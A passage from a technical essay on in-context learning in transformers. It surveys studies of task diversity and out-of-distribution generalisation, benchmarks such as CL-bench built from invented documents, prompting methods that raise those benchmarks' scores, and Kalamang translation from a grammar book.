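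Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute part of this. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification problem and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and described each model's predictions as a weighted average:

```
prediction = s × (selection among training tasks) + (1 − s) × (general procedure)
```

A formula with three fitted constants predicts the share s from the number of tasks and the length of training. In linear regression, predictions based on this formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. In this framework, networks rely on the general procedure early in training because it is simpler, then shift towards selection because it fits the training data better. More tasks delay this shift. In the urn problem, models kept drifting slowly towards selection even with many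 tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had concluded that models above the threshold only move away from selection. If this drift is general, a model's ability to learn new tasks depends on when training stops as well as on how many tasks it was trained on.

### Rules from outside the training region

The new rules in all these tests came from the same distribution as the training rules. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) excluded part of the space of rules from training. They represented each linear rule, which had ten coefficients, as an arrow of length 1, and trained each model only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 180° would include every arrow. They tested the models at all angles, with 50 examples per prompt.

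Models trained on narrow regions did well inside them and much worse outside. Once the training angle reached about 120°, models did equally well everywhere, even on arrows pointing almost opposite to the centre of the training region. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. Selection can't explain success outside the region, because at best it would yield the closest arrow inside.

The held-out region was small, though. In ten dimensions, only about 6% of directions lie more than 120° from a given one, so these models had trained on rules from about 94% of the space. The result doesn't depend on such high coverage, since the change also came near 120° in three dimensions, where the training region covers 75% of the space. Models trained on half of the space or less still did not generalise fully.

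Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training rules, from 4 to 2,048. With few rules, models failed on new rules even inside the training region. With many rules from a narrow region, they succeeded only inside that region, and with many rules from a wide region, they succeeded everywhere. "Task diversity" can therefore mean the number of tasks or how much they differ, and a model needs both. Some researchers use the term for a third quantity, the number of function families in the training data.

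Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on linear rules can handle any rule in the span of its training rules, meaning any rule built by scaling and adding them. For example, if some training rules depend only on an input x₁ and others only on x₂, the model can learn a rule that depends on both, even if no training rule did, but not one that depends on x₃.

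The span alone can't explain the results for ordinary transformers. Arrows within 15° of a fixed direction already span all ten dimensions, so by this rule even the narrowest training region should have been enough, but it wasn't.

### Combinations of familiar functions

Sums of two familiar functions of different kinds are harder for such models. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a model the same size as the one in the 2022 study on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. Given examples of either, it identified the kind and fitted the examples well. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, unless one of the two dominated. It also predicted poorly on waves with frequencies that were almost absent from its training data.

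Transfer could fail even between two types of linear rule. A model trained only on rules with 2 non-zero coefficients out of 20 did poorly on rules where all 20 were non-zero. A model trained on both types did almost as well on each as a model trained on that type alone. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that success depends more on what the training data covers than on a general ability to learn.

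Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked whether a few combinations in training would be enough to unlock the others. They distinguish three levels of generalisation:

- **Intra-task.** The function is new but its family is familiar, such as 3 sin x after training on other multiples of sin x.
- **Intra-problem.** The combination is new, but the model has trained on other combinations of the same sort.
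- **Inter-problem.** The model has trained only on single functions and must now handle combinations.

One small transformer trained on five single functions. Another trained on four of these (sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x) and on sums of sin x and sin 2x. With more than 30 demonstrations, both had errors of 0.00004 or less on single functions. On six sums that neither had trained on, the average error was 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second, though the first was slightly better on sin x plus cos x. Random guesses gave an error of about 0.14, so the first model did learn something about sums, and "fail" is too strong a word for its overall performance.

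Products were harder, but more varied training data helped. A model trained only on single functions had an error of 0.023 on sin x times cos 2x, which no model had trained on. The error fell to 0.0076 with one product in the training data and to 0.0022 with four.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two practical tasks. For tool use, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to call APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The test requests needed several API calls, in combinations that were new to the models. For translation, they trained models from scratch on English and German, then tested them on sentences that mixed the two languages. The model trained on mixed sentences had only translated them into German, and the test asked for English. The scores are percentages for API calls and BLEU for translation:

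| Test | Training | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several API calls | Single calls only | 24.1 | 26.3 |
| Several API calls | Single calls and combinations | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed text into English | German into English | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Mixed text into English | Mixed text into German | 35.7 | 37.7 |

The researchers see the same pattern here as with the functions, but most of the difference between the models existed without demonstrations. For API calls, training on combinations added 4.9 points without demonstrations and 5.7 with them. Demonstrations added 3.0 points for the model trained on combinations and 2.2 for the other. These results mainly show that training on combinations helps with other combinations, and provide little evidence about what a model can learn from its prompt.

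### Arithmetic with a missing coefficient

In *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) used the rule z = ax + by, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each of the 100 pairs (a, b) is one task. A prompt shows values of x, y and z, and the model must infer a and b. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, one demonstration is (132, 5532, 5796). Two demonstrations are normally enough to determine both coefficients.

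They fine-tuned ByT5, a pretrained model with 580 million weights, and replaced every digit with an arbitrary symbol so that arithmetic learned in pretraining wouldn't help. Every test task had a = 5. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Training tasks | Number of tasks | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| a is never 5, but b can be | 90 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
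| Neither a nor b is ever 5 | 81 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

In the middle row, the model had learned to multiply y by 5 and had to do the same to x. It usually managed this with four demonstrations. In the bottom row it almost always failed, although it had trained on the coefficients 4 and 6 and regression would have found the 5 easily. The 81 training tasks span every possible pair of coefficients, so this is another case that the span rule doesn't cover.

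The model's internal state distinguished the new tasks, but the model couldn't turn that information into the right number. Shinto and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the pair (a, b) from the internal state. With four demonstrations, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time, even for the model that had never trained on a 5.

They also varied the number of training tasks, always leaving out a = 5. Accuracy with four demonstrations rose from 0.3% with 30 tasks to 15.8% with 42, 56.9% with 56 and 82.5% with 90. They attribute this to diversity, but the smaller sets also left out other coefficients. The set of 30 tasks had no coefficient above 5, while four of the ten test tasks had b between 6 and 9. That can explain only part of the difference in accuracy, since the model also failed on the other six.

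Extrapolation might have worked with more than 81 training tasks. In the regression experiments, models trained on 64 rules couldn't learn new ones either, and 81 is not many more. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the regression experiments measured average error, while this one required exact answers in an unfamiliar code.

### Applying the results to large language models

The regression experiments show that a transformer can, in principle, learn a rule from its prompt that was not in its training data. They also suggest that this is more likely to succeed when the rule belongs to a family of functions the model knows from training. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as fitting the examples with a function from one of these known families. This combines the two accounts,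 since the model selects the family and learns the details. The private-message test, in which only the two authors were new, fits the same description.

The limits are much less clear for large language models. Their training tasks are far more varied than a set of sine waves, which should favour general procedures over selection. Raventós and colleagues suggest that such models may therefore be able to learn many language tasks quite unlike their training text. But larger size may favour selection. Enlarging their smallest transformer raised the number of tasks it needed, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks relied more on selection. Results from models with a few million weights don't establish how the effects of task variety and size balance in a model many thousands of times larger.

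Pretraining on text didn't remove the limit in the one direct test. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 to fit functions, it could learn new combinations from a prompt only if the fine-tuning data had included some other combinations. But fine-tuning on such narrow data may have made the model less flexible. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) avoids that problem by giving regression examples to GPT-4 and Claude 3 without fine-tuning. Its title calls such models capable regressors, but no one outside the companies that built them knows how many similar number series the models had trained on.

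A harder problem is that there's no agreed way to measure the distance between two natural tasks. For linear rules, the distance is the angle between them. Goddard and colleagues say that it is less clear how to measure similarity for more general problems, and Yadlowsky and colleagues make the same point about families and combinations of tasks in natural language. Suppose a model has trained on English NER and on translation between English and Finnish, and a user asks it to mark names in Finnish. This could count as familiar NER on new text or as a new combination of two skills. Based on the experiments with functions, we would expect success in the first case and possible trouble in the second, but we can't use them to tell which case this is. The familiarity score for NER labels doesn't help either, because it compares only the names of entity types.

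## Tasks written so that no model could have seen them

Researchers can also test large language models directly on material that was not available during training. The private Slack messages were a small test of this kind. Two larger ones are CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on invented or obscure documents, and translation of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Models used the new material in both. However, CL-bench mostly tests whether models can apply rules that a document states outright, and nearly all the improvement in the Kalamang test came from example translations rather than from the grammar book's explanations.

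### Invented laws and drone manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Tencent and Fudan University, had specialists in various fields write 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents containing everything needed for its tasks. To make the material new, the specialists could invent content, such as a programming language or the law of a fictional country, complete with precedents. They could also alter something real, such as a historical event or a scientific definition, or use material too recent or obscure to be common in training data, such as the manual of a newly released product. Writing a context and its tasks (3.8 on average) took about 20 hours.

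One context is the documentation for a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The model must turn operators' requests into code, using only documented functions, and refuse unsafe requests. In one task, an operator wants drone D-998 to fly hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands that the model skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory airspace request and did not specify the drone or the destination.

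The specialists also wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, 31,607 in all, or about 17 per task. GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets them, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one. Gemini's answer met two of the four criteria for the drone task, so it got no credit. People checked 100 of GPT-5.1's judgements and found more than 90% accurate.

GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested at release, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000.

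Because of the all-or-nothing rule, these scores understate how good the answers were. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If its misses had been spread randomly across the criteria, it would have solved about 1%. A score of 23.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to learn three quarters of the material.

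We also can't tell how far model performance is from human performance, because Dou and colleagues have no human baseline. The specialists who wrote the contexts would have had an unfair advantage as test-takers, and other people might lack the background to understand the material. Even a careful person might overlook one formatting rule in a long manual.

### What removing the context proves

To check that models couldn't answer from memory, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. Removing the contexts in *CL-bench Life* (2026), a successor built from everyday material, lowered GPT-5.4's score from 19.3% to 1.7%.

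Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a short description by a research group that tracks benchmarks, says the test measures learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. The control supports the claim about recall, but it is weaker evidence of learning, because any task that depends on a supplied text would pass it. For example, a model can't summarise an article it hasn't been given, however many summaries it has trained on.

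One of CL-bench's own tasks is new only in its numbers. The context gives the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field, and the user asks at what angle it entered. Nobody could answer without the data, but the physics is in textbooks. GPT-5.2 calculated the right angle and still failed the task, because it didn't explain the field direction it had assumed or give the units of the positions.

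A more informative control would remove only the new rule from the context. If the model could still solve the task, it must have known the rule already or worked it out from the rest of the context. Altered facts allow another check, because a model that relies on memory will give the real-world answer instead of the altered one in the context. The main results are sorted by subject rather than by how the content was made, so they don't show whether models did worse when a context contradicted what they already knew.

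The control also has to be repeated for new models, because GPT-5.1's 0.9% is not evidence about them. Dou and colleagues published the tasks and criteria, so models trained since February 2026 may have seen them.

### Learning from documents and learning from demonstrations

Dou and colleagues say CL-bench differs from learning from demonstrations because it gives the model new knowledge to use with reasoning skills it already has. Writing code from a manual and deciding a case under a statute are familiar kinds of task, even if the manual and the statute are invented. Success on CL-bench therefore shows that a model can apply a new rule it has been told, but not that it could have inferred the rule from input-output pairs. The experiments with random and swapped labels tested whether models could do that.

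One of the four categories, empirical discovery and simulation, comes closer to learning from examples because it includes tasks in which the model has to find a pattern in experimental data. Models solved 11.8% of the tasks in this category on average, about 6 points lower than in the others. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that inferring laws is harder than applying them. That is plausible, but these tasks also have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens against 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories, and longer inputs lowered scores throughout the benchmark.

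Scores also varied greatly among tasks that state their rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, but most solved under 15% of those on invented mathematical systems. The difficulty of the reasoning evidently matters as much as whether the task states its rules.

### What newer methods add

Zhong and colleagues investigated why models that meet most criteria solve so few tasks. They divided the criteria into two main kinds. Some concern the content of the answer. Others concern local specifications, which are rules in the context about the answer's required form or the steps it must include. For example, a context might require the exact text "Sequence_Gap_Warning" in a log whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words fails the task.

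Specifications made up 55.4% of the criteria and content 22.6%, while the two classifiers disagreed on the rest. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and 75.3% of those missed criteria were specifications. That is only slightly above the 71% share that specifications had among all criteria on which the classifiers agreed. The more useful finding is that a model could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question, although 95.5% could be traced to the context.

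Their method, PSCI, has the model make four passes:

1. It lists the rules in the context that a valid answer must follow.
2. It writes an answer with that list in the prompt.
3. It checks the answer against each rule.
4. It repairs whatever fails.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's, a much smaller open model, from 14.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the list with one made for another task lowered GPT-5.1's score below its original 22.6%, and using the same amount of computation for general criticism of the answer brought no improvement. The improvement therefore depends on having the right rules, not just on reviewing the answer again.

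However, the prompt for the first pass includes sample rule lists from other tasks, which may teach the model what CL-bench's criteria usually require. A fine-tuned tagger gains a similar advantage when it learns its annotators' conventions.

Zhong and colleagues also report that twelve existing methods for searching long documents or checking answers scored at most one point higher than giving the model the whole context. They conclude that finding the relevant passage isn't the main problem. But the scores for these methods are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks. The margin of error would then be nearly 5 points, so a method could have helped almost as much as PSCI without the comparison reliably showing it.

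A second approach turns part of the checking over to ordinary code. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, had a model convert each context into a structured checklist and write small programs to test answers against it. If the programs find at least two violations, the model corrects its answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first for the whole of CL-bench and then for empirical discovery and simulation alone:

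| Model | All tasks, plain prompt | All tasks, checklist | Empirical, plain prompt | Empirical, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 4.5 |

The checklist helped all four models overall but lowered their scores on the empirical tasks. Most of these drops are within the margin of error because there are only 199 such tasks, but a list of stated rules would probably not help much when the model has to discover the rule. PSCI, however, raised GPT-5.1's score on these tasks from 18.2% to 21.2%.

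The same comparison also tested a method from *From Context to Skills* (2026), in which copies of a model give one another practice tasks on a context and write down the skills they find useful. The method used about 15 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and barely changed the four models' scores.

*Context-CoT* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on written-out reasoning that draws on supplied contexts, which raised its CL-bench score from 9.1% to 12.9%. Training on the answers alone helped only slightly. Like MetaICL, which trained a model to use demonstrations, this method changes the weights to make the model better at learning from its prompt.

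### Everyday contexts and the current scores

*CL-bench Life* has 405 tasks based on group chats, bank statements, fitness logs and similar records. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on this task in *Ask Before You Answer*, and all four replied in chess notation.

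QERA has the model write out what the user wants and what it needs to look up before it answers, then check the answer and repair it. The share of tasks solved rose from 17.5% to 28.4% for Grok 4.7, from 19.0% to 24.7% for Kimi K3, and from 14.6% to 21.0% on average over four models. PSCI averaged 18.2% with sample lists taken from the original CL-bench, so it helps beyond the benchmark its creators tested it on.

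Qi and colleagues added the parts of QERA one at a time for GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model:

| Prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 12.1 | 67.1 |
| + fixed general instructions | 17.0 | 70.9 |
| + list of the user's requirements | 16.8 | 72.0 |
| + list of facts to look up | 18.8 | 72.5 |
| + checking and repair | 16.5 | 73.2 |

The fixed instructions, which are the same for every task, tell the model to do things such as read all the relevant material, include every item that qualifies and show the figures behind each total. These instructions alone raised the number of solved tasks as much as the whole method did, although the later steps helped the model meet more individual criteria. With 405 tasks, differences of a point or two in the middle column mean little. Much of the apparent failure to learn from the context was therefore a failure to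 guess how thorough the answer had to be. Similarly, in classification, a list of the allowed labels often helped as much as five demonstrations.

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues still gave PSCI's 28.1% as the best reported result on the original CL-bench. That result came from GPT-5.1, which is now an old model, and newer models may well do better with the same method. But scores on these tests haven't always risen with general ability. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, and with a plain prompt neither Grok 4.7 nor Kimi K3 beat the 19.3% that GPT-5.4 had scored on *CL-bench Life* several months earlier.

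### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

A grammar book contains both rules and examples, so researchers can use one to test which of the two a model learns from. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested models on Kalamang, which is spoken in a small part of eastern Indonesia and barely appears on the web. The materials were the linguist Eline Visser's grammar of more than 500 pages, a bilingual word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. The book was too long for most models' context windows at the time, so the researchers used a program to retrieve words, sentences and passages related to each test sentence. They also fine-tuned models on the book.

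They scored translations with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in the translation with those in a reference. It is an F-score like the ones for NER, but it gives recall more weight than precision:

```
chrF = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)
```

A word with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns some credit, which suits a language in which endings carry much of the grammar. These are the best scores, out of 100:

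| Direction | Best model | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google said that the model, whose context window could hold the whole book, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This is a much better comparison than one with a fluent speaker, but there was only one human learner, so the scores don't show how much human learners vary.

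In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a language by reading about its grammar, as these results seemed to show. They separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which models do see in training. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on translated sentences also performed comparably to a large language model given the grammar book.

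Translated sentences are, in effect, demonstrations. The models did learn something new from their prompts, since they couldn't have known the Kalamang words, but they learned it mainly from these input-output pairs. Some of this may amount to looking up words and phrases in similar sentences, as with retrieved examples in NER. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information did help with two other tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and labelling the parts of its words.

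This is consistent with the CL-bench results. A model can follow a rule such as "request airspace before take-off" without combining it with other rules, and the drone manual has no worked examples that would make the rule redundant. Translating a sentence requires many grammatical rules at once, and a similar sentence with its translation already shows most of them in use. The human learner had both the explanations and the examples, so we can't tell whether people get more from the explanations than models do.

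It is also becoming less certain that Kalamang is unseen, because Visser's grammar has been freely available online since 2022 and a newer model may have trained on it. A high score today would mean little without the same model's score when it is given no materials.

### Applying the same controls to NER and summarisation

None of CL-bench's 18 subcategories is named entity recognition or summarisation. The meeting transcripts and group chats in *CL-bench Life* are closer to summarisation, but the test has no separate summarisation score.

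For NER, a comparable test could use invented documents and an invented entity type. Guidelines for a fictional port might define a "grey vessel" as any ship that has been in harbour for more than three nights without unloading. The model would label the same test documents with neither the definition nor demonstrations, with each alone, and with both. Success with the definition alone would show that the model can apply a stated rule. If it also succeeded with only the demonstrations, and a nearest-neighbour program given the same examples failed, that would show it had inferred the rule.

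The entity type's name shouldn't give the rule away, and changing the definition to "fewer than three nights" should change the model's answers. Annotators given only the same page of guidelines would provide the human baseline, and their disagreements would show how clear the definition is.

Summarisation needs a different control, because removing the article makes the task impossible. The researcher should keep the article in the prompt and remove an unusual requirement, such as a newsletter's rule that every summary must begin with whoever bears the cost. The difference in how often summaries follow the rule with and without it in the prompt would measure what the model learned from the prompt. An overall quality score would mostly measure how well the model could already summarise.
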